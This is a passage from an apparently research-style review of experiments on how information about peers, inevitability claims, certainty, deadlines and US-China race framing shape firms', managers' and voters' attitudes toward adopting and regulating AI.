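A second experiment, by an overlapping team, dealt only with AI. *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of firms by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. In the last quarter of 2025, 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries answered all the key questions, mostly by telephone and through a senior executive. Each firm guessed what share of similar firms in its own country had invested in AI by June 2025, and what share had done so in Germany, France and Italy. Interviewers then told half of the firms the actual shares, which came from an earlier round of the survey.

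These firms had also guessed too low, by an average of 14 percentage points for their own country and 7 for the three large ones. Hearing the figures raised the share of domestic peers that firms expected to invest in AI over the next year from 23.6% to 27.9%. Firms that heard the figures also expected to put more of their own total investment into AI over the next twelve months, 10.13% against 8.33% in the control group (p < 0.001).

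The treatment also worked in reverse. Among the minority of firms that had overestimated their domestic peers, those that heard the true figure planned to spend less on AI than comparable firms that did not.

Baumann and colleagues then estimated the effects of domestic and foreign peers separately. Each extra percentage point in the expected share of domestic peers investing in AI raised a firm's planned AI spending by 0.57 percentage points of its total investment. For peers in Germany, France and Italy, the estimate was −0.22, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

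This separation depends on a statistical model, because every informed firm heard both figures. The model compares firms whose estimates were wrong in different ways, such as one that was right about the large countries but guessed far too low for its own. It assumes that these firms would otherwise have reacted to the information in the same way. That might not hold if, for example, managers who know little about their local rivals are also easier to influence. The sample also includes German, French and Italian firms, for which the "foreign" figure includes their own country.

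Still, the contrast makes it less likely that executives were giving the answer they thought the interviewer wanted. They heard both figures within a few seconds of each other, and an executive who wanted to seem up to date had equal reason to react to either. If the result holds more widely, telling a firm that companies abroad are ahead in AI would do little to speed up its own adoption. But the firms heard nothing about the United States or China, and governments may react differently.

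### What the 0.57 measures

The estimate of 0.57 from the European experiment can't be used as b in the formula 1/(1 − b), because b compares one share of firms with another. The experiment measures how a firm's belief about the share of firms that invest in AI at all affects the share of its own investment that it puts into AI. Using 0.57 as b would imply that firms' responses to one another more than double any lasting push towards adoption, but the experiment doesn't support that calculation.

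Suppose eight out of ten firms already invest in AI. All ten then raise their estimate of the share of their peers who will invest by ten points. In response, the eight each raise AI's share of their investment by about 7 points, while the other two still spend nothing on it. The average across all ten firms rises by 5.7 points, which gives a slope of 0.57. But b is zero, because the share of firms that invest in AI is still 80%.

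Baumann and colleagues did the calculation needed for b, using whether a firm planned any AI investment as the outcome. The estimate was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The outcome varied little, since 78% of the firms in the control group already planned some AI investment.

The units in the Italian experiment match better, because both the belief and the outcome concern whether firms adopt. But the belief covers AI or robots, while the outcome covers only robots. A firm that already uses AI and then buys robots does not add to the number of firms using either. If plans for AI did not respond, the slope for the two technologies together would therefore lie between zero and 0.704. A slope of 0.704 would multiply the effect of a lasting push by about 3.4, but because it is below one, a forecast still could not create its own outcome.

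Each experiment measures only an average effect, so managers could still respond more strongly to rivals' expected adoption near a tipping point. The treatments raised the share of rivals that managers expected to adopt by only four to eight percentage points, to a little under 30%. No one yet knows what managers would do if they expected half or nine tenths of their rivals to adopt.

### Keeping up with rivals or learning from them

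A firm may respond to its peers' adoption because it fears losing customers to them, or because it takes their adoption as evidence that the technology works. Economists call these the competition channel and the learning channel.

A firm that fears its rivals could respond to any believable prediction that they will adopt AI, even if the software is poor. A firm that learns from its peers needs peers who have tried the software, so it learns nothing from a founder's prediction that every firm will soon use it, unless the founder knows something about the product that the firm does not.

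Both research teams try to separate the effect of competition from that of learning by considering a monopolist, which has no rivals to fear but can still learn from other firms. If competition matters, firms with more competitors should respond more strongly. The European results fit this prediction. The slope was about 0.80 in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones. It was 0.84 for firms with below-median turnover and 0.43 for larger firms. It was also higher for firms that export little and for those whose products are hard to trade across borders.

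These comparisons are weak evidence. In each pair, the information changed beliefs too little in one of the two groups to estimate the slope reliably, and Baumann and colleagues call the pattern only suggestive. Small firms may also know less about AI than large ones and so have more to learn from their peers. The lack of response to foreign peers is also ambiguous. A Portuguese firm may ignore German firms because they do not compete for its customers, or because what works in Germany is a poor guide to what works in Portugal.

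In Italy, the estimated effect for robots was somewhat larger in concentrated markets and among firms with high profit margins, but it was also larger among firms with small market shares. None of these differences was statistically significant. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part, because even firms that face little competition responded. But firms in concentrated markets still have competitors, and a firm with two rivals may watch them more closely than a firm with fifty.

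A sharper test would give each firm news that bears on only one channel. Researchers could tell some firms that their rivals had adopted AI because of a subsidy, which suggests a competitive threat but is little evidence of AI's quality. They could tell others that a similar firm in a distant market had adopted it with good results. No one has yet run such an experiment, so the evidence shows at most that facts about domestic peers change firms' plans, probably through both channels, in unknown proportions.

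### Why the results for AI differ

The Italian and European results may be compatible. The Italian firms said whether they would use AI at all by 2027, and the European firms said how much they would spend on it. Baumann and colleagues found no significant effect on whether firms planned to spend anything, either. Information about rivals may lead firms that have already decided to use AI to spend more on it, without persuading many others to start.

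The Italian firms also read a combined figure for AI and robots. In metalworking and engineering, where 46% of firms used robots, a manager who learned that most competitors used "robotics and/or artificial intelligence" might reasonably have taken this to mean robots. The European firms heard a figure for AI alone.

Cullen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, more firms already planned to adopt AI than robots, which left less room for an increase. In the control group, 48% intended to use predictive AI by 2027 and 52% generative AI, compared with 38% for robots. Second, firms mostly use AI experimentally, so managers may feel less need to copy a rival that is only trying it out. The European result counts somewhat against the second explanation, because firms there responded to news about AI even though only 9% of them made significant use of it.

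A third experiment, Menkhoff's *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (2025), supports an effect on AI adoption. According to Cullen and colleagues, Menkhoff gave German firms information about AI's productivity gains and about adoption rates in their industry. The firms came to think that AI could do more for productivity, and they adopted more of it. On this description, the information about productivity may have persuaded them as much as the information about their rivals.

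### Managers who heard about job losses

After a firm buys an AI system, middle managers may still decide how much work their teams hand to it. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested how managers respond to information about AI's effects on productivity and jobs. In November 2025 they recruited 1,995 managers, about half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each manager to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. The control video described AI companies and their products, the second presented evidence that AI raises productivity, and the third presented evidence that it displaces workers.

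The managers then answered questions about their plans, and 1,863 answered enough to be included in the analysis. Merritt and colleagues combined the answers into scores and reported them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The video on job losses lowered managers' intention to adopt or expand AI by 0.43 standard deviations, and their willingness to argue for it within their organisation by 0.46. About two thirds of the managers who saw the video scored below the control group's average on each measure.

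Managers who saw this video also planned smaller teams, by 0.21 standard deviations. They cut back on both AI and staff, whereas a manager who saw AI as a cheap replacement for staff might have been expected to adopt more AI and hire fewer people. Merritt and colleagues attribute most of the retreat from AI to managers seeing fewer benefits and more risks in it, but these beliefs explain little of the fall in staffing plans. The researchers suggest that a general sense of uncertainty might account for that fall.

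The productivity video had almost no average effect on plans to adopt AI (0.03 standard deviations), and the data make a gain of more than about 0.15 unlikely. Managers' willingness to argue for AI rose slightly, by 0.11 standard deviations overall and by about 0.2 among those whose teams did not yet use AI daily. One likely reason the effects were small is that most of these managers already favored AI. Before watching any video, over 70% felt positive about it and nearly three quarters said their teams used it at least a few times a week.

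Some of the response to the job-loss video may reflect what managers thought the researchers wanted to hear. Right after the video, before being asked about their plans, managers had to identify its main message, and the correct answer was that AI could cause widespread job losses. The productivity video came with a similar question and had little effect, which suggests that wanting to please the researchers doesn't explain the whole response. But the productivity video may have had little effect because managers who were already enthusiastic had more room to lose enthusiasm than to gain it.

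Both videos contained forecasts as well as findings. The job-loss video included a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could expose 300 million jobs to automation, and a prediction by the head of Ford that AI would replace over half of American white-collar jobs. The managers who heard these forecasts wanted less AI, even though the forecasts are close to the kind of claim that might be expected to speed up delegation.

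However, the video did not quite claim that AI was inevitable, because it ended by warning that adopting AI today could displace people in the managers' own teams. This presents the job losses as a result of the managers' choice, which gives those who want to protect their staff a clear reason to hold back. If the video had said that the jobs would disappear whatever they did, managers would not have had that reason and might have reacted quite differently. Since the video mixed research findings, predictions and this warning, the experiment cannot show which of them changed managers' minds.

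The productivity video ended with the claim that adopting AI now could put managers' teams at the forefront of competitiveness. This mild appeal to the fear of falling behind did not, on average, make managers plan to adopt more AI. Stronger language or a named competitor might have had more effect.

### Facts about peers and claims about the future

The firms in Italy and in the wider European sample received a specific figure, from a central bank survey, about what similar firms had already done. Inevitability claims usually concern all firms and an unspecified future, and often come from people who sell AI. When the firms revised their estimates of current adoption, they gave the survey figure a weight of only about a quarter in Italy and a third in the European experiment, and relied on their earlier guess for the rest. They would probably give a founder's blog post less weight, although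 they may see many such posts and only one survey figure.

The direction of the effect also depends on what people already believe. Accurate figures raised planned spending because most firms had underestimated their peers' investment in AI. If publicity had led them to overestimate it, the same figures would have lowered planned spending. By the end of 2025, three years of claims that AI was about to transform every business had not convinced most managers that their rivals were already far ahead. The average European firm thought that only about 16% of similar domestic firms had invested in AI.

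How much the firms underestimated their peers depends on how adoption is counted. The figures that Baumann and colleagues gave to firms averaged about 28%, because they included any firm that had ever invested in AI. Cullen and colleagues mention another EU survey, in which 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. By that narrower measure, a guess of 16% was nearly right. Firms may therefore have responded partly to a broad definition of adoption. A true statistic in a press release could exaggerate rivals' use of AI in the same way.

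None of these experiments gave all firms the same figures and added an inevitability claim for only half, so none isolates the effect of such a claim. They do show that firms' plans can respond to beliefs about other firms, which is one of the things that would have to happen for such a claim to work.

### From plans to deployments

The Italian, European and managers' experiments measured only intentions, which people stated within minutes of receiving the information. A firm that plans to raise its AI spending may later lack the money or skilled staff, and superiors may overrule a manager who has just watched a worrying video. Firms and managers may also forget what they heard or saw, and it is unclear whether a figure heard once would still affect a budget decision six months later.

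Spending on AI also does not always lead to delegation. In the European survey, 30% of firms did not use AI and another 32% used it very infrequently. Of the main reasons given by firms that did use it, 28% concerned improving core processes and only 12% concerned reducing personnel costs. A rise in planned AI spending from 8.33% to 10.13% might therefore mean that firms hand over very little work, or that a few firms hand over a lot.

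According to its registry entry, the Italian team plans to find out what the firms did next, using administrative employment records and a second survey about twelve months after the first. Cullen and colleagues add that tax and customs data could show whether the informed firms were more likely to buy from companies that sell robots. When they revised their paper in February 2026, they still had only the survey answers from 2025.

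## Experiments on certainty and deadlines

The experiments on firms changed what managers believed about their rivals. Claims that AI is inevitable, or that a point of no return is near, also convey certainty or a deadline. Psychologists and economists have tested the effects of both, mostly in studies of elections, traffic laws and climate change. Most participants would have to live with a change that someone else decided on, so the results are better evidence on resignation and backlash than on firms that delegate early.

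### Liking what seems likely

For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the US presidential election of November 7, 2000. The survey opened with a forecast, supposedly from analysts who had predicted the last four elections to within one percentage point. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a 51% to 43% victory for Al Gore, through a tie, to a victory for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be on a nine-point scale.

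Republicans rated both Bush and Gore more highly when the forecast favoured that candidate. The enthusiasm of supporters who expect to win could explain the higher ratings for Bush, but not those for Gore. Democrats liked Gore less when he seemed likely to lose, and there were weaker signs that they liked Bush more when he seemed likely to win (p = 0.07). Kay and colleagues call this rationalisation, meaning that people adjust what they want to fit what they expect. The 88 independent or undecided respondents showed no clear trend, although they should have moved most if people were simply following the crowd.

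The published statistics imply that the forecast accounts for roughly 17% of the variation in Republicans' ratings of each candidate and about 5% of the variation in Democrats' ratings of Gore. The figure for Republicans is surprisingly large for a few lines at the top of a survey, but only about 17 Republicans read each version, so the true effect could be much smaller.

In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance that tuition fees would rise or fall, by a large or small amount, over the next three years. Students found a large increase less undesirable when it was more likely, and a large cut less attractive when it was less likely. Probability made no clear difference to their view of small changes, which suggests that people rationalise only what matters to them.

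Kay and colleagues also tested how far these statements changed beliefs, with another 183 students. The students rated how likely the change seemed on a nine-point scale. Those who read that its probability was 20% gave an average rating of 4.26, and those who read 80% gave 6.00. The estimates were attributed to the university's own trustees, yet they moved beliefs only part of the way toward the stated probabilities.

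If forecasts about AI work in the same way, an office worker who reads that software will probably take over half her job may start to see advantages in it. She would then stop opposing the change because she minds it less, even if she hasn't concluded that opposition is hopeless. But Kay and colleagues measured only how desirable people found an outcome, not whether Republicans stayed home on election day or whether students would have skipped a protest against higher fees.

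### Certain and very likely

Reactance, the urge to win back a threatened freedom, should have the opposite effect. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons suggested in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012) that certainty determines which response people have. In most earlier studies of rationalisation, the event had already happened or definitely would, whereas people in studies of reactance could usually still get around the restriction.

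Laurin and colleagues first tested this on 76 undergraduates, all of whom read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they would support the lower limits and how much the change would annoy them.

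Students who thought the law was certain viewed it more favourably than the control group did (a standardised coefficient of 0.26, p = 0.04), and those who thought it was only likely viewed it less favourably (−0.18, p = 0.06). Among students who often drove in the city, the coefficients were 0.41 and −0.40. Those who rarely drove showed neither effect.

In the second study, 258 American adults read about using a phone while driving. Some read that a ban was certain, some that there was a very small chance of officials voting it down, and some that there was a reasonable chance. A control group read only about the dangers. In each group, half read about the United States and half about India. When the ban was certain, those who read about the United States said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than did those who read about India. When the ban was only likely, the difference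 was reversed.

In the Indian version, certainty about the ban made no significant difference to people's attitudes. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that people infer a ban nobody opposes must be a good policy, and one still facing a vote must have flaws. People could have drawn that inference about the Indian ban too.

Both studies were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. Some of the p-values in the second study may be too low, because Laurin and colleagues compared two groups at a time but reported degrees of freedom for a comparison of four. If their test statistics are ordinary ones for two groups, the difference from the American control group has a p-value of about 0.06 for the certain ban and 0.10 for the very likely ban, instead of the published 0.02 and 0.04. The p-values for the differences between the American and Indian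 versions, and for the overall difference among the four American groups, remain below 0.05. The evidence that certainty changes people's response is therefore stronger than the evidence that a "very likely" ban makes them more resistant than no news.

The tuition study seems to contradict this result, because students were more accepting of a large increase when its probability was 80% than when it was 20%. But that study had no control group, since every student was given a probability. Both forecasts might have made students dislike the increase more, with the 20% forecast having the larger effect. If so, reactance would weaken as a change becomes more likely and give way to rationalisation only when it becomes certain. Laurin and colleagues found no difference between their "very likely" and "somewhat likely" groups, but with so few people they could easily have missed one. The two studies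 also concern different kinds of change, since a fee increase costs students money without forbidding them to do anything.

The second study by Laurin and colleagues repeats the pattern of their first, but it comes from the same team, so it offers limited support as a replication. Rationalisation also draws on the older theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people change their attitudes to match what they have done. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested one of that theory's classic results in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people. Participants wrote an essay against their own view, and some had more freedom than others to refuse. The theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will change their attitudes more, but the replication found no significant difference. It did not test how people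 respond to outcomes they cannot control, so it does not refute Kay or Laurin, but it does show that famous results from small experiments in this area can fail to replicate in a large one.

If the pattern is real, "AI will certainly do this work" and "AI will very probably do this work" could have opposite effects on the same listener. Barnett and colleagues' claim of inevitability corresponds to the certain ban, and Clark's forecast, with its probability of 60% or more, corresponds to the likely one. Someone who wanted to weaken opposition to AI would then do better to persuade people that it was certain than that it was 95% likely.

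But the listener has to believe that the outcome is certain. Laurin and colleagues point out that people may see a restriction as uncertain even when it is definite, and that their perception may matter more than the facts. A translator who reads on an AI company's website that the end of her profession is inevitable may conclude that it is only quite likely. She would then be in the same position as the people who resisted. The company's claim might lead readers who trust it to resign themselves to the outcome, and lead those who only half believe it to push back.

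Reactions also depend on whether listeners see the change as a loss of freedom. The translator probably does, but for the head of her agency it is an extra option. The managers who planned to use less AI after watching a video about job losses might have been showing reactance on behalf of their staff, or they might have wanted to avoid harming them. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalise a very sudden or abhorrent restriction, such as a law under which the state arranged all marriages. People who see losing their occupation that way might resist it even if they were sure it was coming.

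### Before and after a change takes effect

The laws in the 2012 studies were hypothetical or still in the future. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) followed three real changes: San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people rationalised the change more in the days after it took effect than in the days before, even though they had known it was coming.

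Some of the samples were very small. In San Francisco, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin used a Facebook page to survey 29 residents on the day before the ban and 50 in the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favourably. With so few people, a slightly different mix of respondents could produce such a shift, and there was no comparison city without a ban. The case for a general effect depends on attitudes having shifted in the same direction in three places, and on Laurin having registered one of the studies in advance.

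The response probably also varies with the issue. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, while the Supreme Court's legalisation of same-sex marriage produced a smaller shift in attitudes.

Inevitability claims are about the future, but these studies suggest that much of the rationalisation occurs only after a change takes effect. A hospital's nurses might object to software that schedules their shifts until the Monday it starts, then find more to like in it by Friday. Rationalisation would then do less to make people start delegating decisions to AI than to make them reluctant to stop. A forecast would still matter if it led the hospital to install the software earlier, because the nurses would also begin to accept it earlier.

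### Games with a deadline

Economists have studied how people respond to deadlines in games where a group must raise enough money in time to prevent a loss. The games model climate change, but they also fit the situation of legislators or unions who can stop a change only if enough of them act.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it did not, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

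A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. A player who pays nothing in a group that fails still has €40 but risks losing all of it, so they keep an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target at 90% risk, one at 50%, and none at 10%. A severe and probable loss therefore made cooperation much more common, but half the groups still failed at 90% risk.

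Those players knew exactly how much they had to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested groups of ten with either a known or an uncertain threshold. When players knew the threshold was 150 units, most groups reached it, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units, cooperation collapsed.

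A calculation shows why. Suppose each of ten players loses €15 if the group misses the threshold, and each unit costs its contributor €1. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others have given 149, the last unit saves its contributor €15. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, the same unit lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the contributor and €1.50 to the group. The group would gain from the contribution, but no selfish player would make it.

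In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups often cooperated when the range of possible thresholds was narrow but almost always failed when it was wide. Reducing the uncertainty helped only if it fell far enough.

Forecasts about AI resemble the uncertain threshold. People disagree about when a point of no return will come and what would make it irreversible, and some think it has already passed. Even a legislator who takes the danger seriously can tell herself that her bill probably won't be decisive. A vague warning could therefore alarm many people without getting them to act together, while an exact and credible date might do both.

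A group in Milinski's game can also fall too far behind to succeed. Six players can add at most €24 in a round, so a group with €40 after seven rounds can finish with no more than €112, which is short of the target. Any later payment is wasted. If someone falsely persuaded a group that it could no longer succeed, each player who believed it would have reason to stop paying, and the group would fail although it could have succeeded. This would be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense.

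However, this reasoning assumes that falling short is no better than doing nothing, which is not true of many decisions about delegation. If it is too late to keep people in control of securities trading, it may still be possible to keep them in control of welfare claims. A claim that it is "too late" to stop AI can therefore discourage people from pursuing partial successes still available.

The games also don't model a firm that fears missing its chance to join. All the players want to prevent the same loss, and each player's payment helps the others. By contrast, a firm that rushes to adopt AI before a supposed deadline may put pressure on its rivals. These results therefore cannot show whether deadlines cause preemptive delegation.

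### Frightening messages about the climate

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the threshold or how much others are contributing. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One described the consequences of climate change in bleak terms. It increased people's willingness to share information on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other intervention, but reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that earned money for planting trees. Alarmed people may spread a warning without doing more about the danger.

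The bleak message did not claim that it was too late, so the result is only indirect evidence about fatalism. There is more evidence on whether warnings work better when they come with something useful to do. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles on frightening messages, many of them about health. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. They worked better when they also included statements that a recommended action was effective and that people could carry it out.

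An inevitability claim does the reverse, because it presents a large change as something no action will stop. Warnings like Amodei's, which come with a request for more work on safeguards, are closer to the messages that worked well. But a vaccination protects the person who gets it, whereas a letter to a legislator about AI helps only if many other people write too. People may be harder to convince that an action is effective when its effect depends on what others do.

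### Experiments that mention AI

Some people already talk about technology with resignation. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) reports on a citizens' panel about a technique that uses fibre-optic cables to detect vibrations. One participant said "you just have to accept the inevitable advance [of technology]", though only a few panel members expressed this kind of powerlessness. Such remarks are evidence of resignation but not of its cause, and the participant may have learned it from speeches about technology or from watching local services close.

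An experiment could separate these causes by giving three randomly assigned groups the same facts about AI, then telling one that AI will certainly take over some function, another that it very likely will, and the third that the outcome depends on choices not yet made. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison and then measured support for regulation or willingness to delegate. Several recent experiments have made similar comparisons.

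UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment in which the political scientists Menon and Zhang tested how forecasts of AI's arrival at different dates affect people's attitudes to automation. Even people who read that AI could soon take jobs did not become very worried. Menon and Zhang did not test whether participants found the forecasts credible, so participants may have been calm about an early date or may have disbelieved it. The experiment also did not include the claim that it will soon be too late to act, which differs from a forecast that AI will arrive soon.

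*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested warnings about different harms on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. This counts against the idea that the largest threat provokes the most opposition. But the themes differ in many ways besides how much control they leave people. For example, people can imagine losing a job more easily than extinction, and they know others who have lost one.

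The closest work on human control comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues. Its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews and focus groups in which people first discussed AI and then read that it processes data and is not aware in the way humans are. Some had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over society. After reading the explanation, they began to talk about AI as a technology that people can control. In *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the institute advises campaigners that separating AI from human intelligence "reduces fatalism and fear".

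The focus groups are weak evidence for this advice. According to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), they involved 36 people in six online sessions, with no comparison groups that had the same discussion without the explanation. The institute also ran survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. In those experiments, explaining how people select data, test programs and interpret results made participants less likely to think that AI can function without humans. The control group read nothing, so part of the difference could come from reading any thoughtful message about AI.

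The explanation also addresses only one meaning of "taking over". A clerk may be relieved to learn that AI is not conscious but still expect her employer to replace her with it. To reduce that kind of fatalism, a message would have to show that employers or governments can decide otherwise and sometimes do.

### When people think an AI has predicted their choice

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people act differently when they think an AI has already predicted what they will do. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first held $1, and the second held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take it alone, or nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The prediction was fixed before they chose, so taking both boxes always earned $1 more than taking only the second.

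Even so, 41% of participants in the first study gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined what was in the second box. In a larger study, the figures were above 40% and about 15%. No AI had actually made any predictions. In other scenarios, including a job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI, so the effect does not depend on the predictor being a machine.

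This shows that people may change their behaviour because they think someone has foreseen it. But the participants didn't know the prediction, and it determined how much money they could win. With an inevitability claim, people know the prediction, and it is about what society will do. Someone who hears that AI will take over bookkeeping has no comparable reason to act as predicted.

Naito and Shirado also describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in a five-round version. The supposed AI made the same prediction for each participant in every round, yet its accuracy rose from 51% to 59% as participants changed their behaviour. The change came mainly from participants who were always predicted to take both boxes. The second box was always empty for them, so they earned nothing by choosing it alone and $1 by taking both. They could learn this from their winnings without believing in the AI's foresight.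 The prediction therefore helped make itself come true, but partly by changing the rewards. Belief may still have played a part, because 31% were still taking only the second box in the final round, twice the share in the earlier random condition.

### From individuals to boards and ministries

How these results apply to an organisation depends on whether the people affected by a decision are also the ones making it. The students in the speed-limit study could not stop the law, but a board considering whether to automate its claims department can still reject automation, so it cannot treat the outcome as certain before it decides. An inevitability claim may still influence the directors by changing what they expect competitors to do, but the experiments on firms test that effect more directly than any study of speed limits.

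The claims department's staff are more like the students. They may come to accept the automation of their work if the board announces that it will definitely happen, but might resist if the board says it is likely and subject to review. A board that knew this research would therefore have a reason to present its plans as final. Doing so would make delegation easier to carry out after the board had chosen it for other reasons.

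Ministers decide whether their own departments use AI, but they may see its development abroad as something they can only adapt to, as Dignum says many policymakers do. Rationalisation could then affect them as it does other people, perhaps more strongly, since Kay and colleagues found it only among people who cared about the outcome. But ministers' advisers and opponents may challenge a claim that nothing can be done. None of these experiments had groups discuss whether a forecast was true, so they don't show whether discussion would correct a mistaken belief or spread it to the whole cabinet.

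The experiments also measured responses over minutes or days, while a ministry may spend years on a law. Over that time, the effect on voters could matter more than the effect on the minister. If constant claims of certainty led many voters to accept automated welfare decisions, a minister who privately doubted the claims would still face less pressure to require a human decision. If the claims angered voters instead, she might have to act against AI sooner than planned.

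## Surveys on the race with China

Race framings could also ease the pressure on a minister to regulate AI, if they made voters fear China's progress more than unsafe AI.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment, published in January 2019, in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race on Americans. Everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles. One argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of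 all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". On average they weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

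Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead of China didn't change either answer much.

Even the Musk result is weak evidence. Testing three articles on two statements makes six comparisons, and if no article had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would still be about a quarter. The same warning also did little when it came with Hawking's words, which is odd. The nationalist article failed among people who had all already read that a race was under way. The experiment therefore measured what a call to win adds once people believe in the race, and it had no group that had read nothing about one.

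### Experiments since then

A poll by America's New Majority Project came closer to the missing comparison by asking the same Americans the same question twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% preferred limits and 33% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible.

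This is a large shift, but the survey had no control group that answered the question twice without hearing about China in between, so some people may have given the answer they thought the pollster wanted. The project also advises its readers that the threat of China "can soften support for restrictions", so the result was useful to it. In the project's own figures, more people still wanted limits than wanted speed.

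Two randomised experiments give some idea of what to expect, although the messages they tested didn't mention a rival country. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 among people who read a sentence about AI solving the world's problems and 2.41 among those who read one about AI possibly ending humanity. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read neither sentence. But Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that good news about AI's effect on the environment made Americans less favourable to regulating AI.

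The clearest randomised evidence on race framing comes from an experiment in China. Its registry entry, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, describes two messages, one about competition between China and the United States and one about hostile American policies. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports that such messages made Chinese internet users more willing to give their personal data to private companies. The researchers think nationalism is the likely reason.

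People in this experiment relaxed a safeguard on their own data because of a contest between states. Giving a company one's data is very different from wanting the state to drop its safety rules, and Americans might respond differently. But talk of a race in one country may also loosen restraints in its rival.

### Separate questions and forced choices

Survey results on the AI race depend heavily on whether respondents have to give anything up. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 adults surveyed that spring rated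 the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and about 72% chose 6 or more. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win.

The two results are closer than the headlines suggest, because Pew's figure rises to 77% when it includes people who answered "somewhat". But neither organisation asked what respondents would give up for their country to lead in AI. Someone can want that lead and still want rules on AI, just as she can want her country to lead in medicine without abolishing the rules on drug trials.

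In 2025, Gallup surveyed Americans about AI leadership and safety with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", and only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. At least 59% must therefore have held both views, so most people who wanted the United States to lead would accept a slower pace for safety. However, the question about safety and speed did not mention China.

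Other pollsters have put China, or the race itself, into the choice:

- In late June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution in AI development, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" in order to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.
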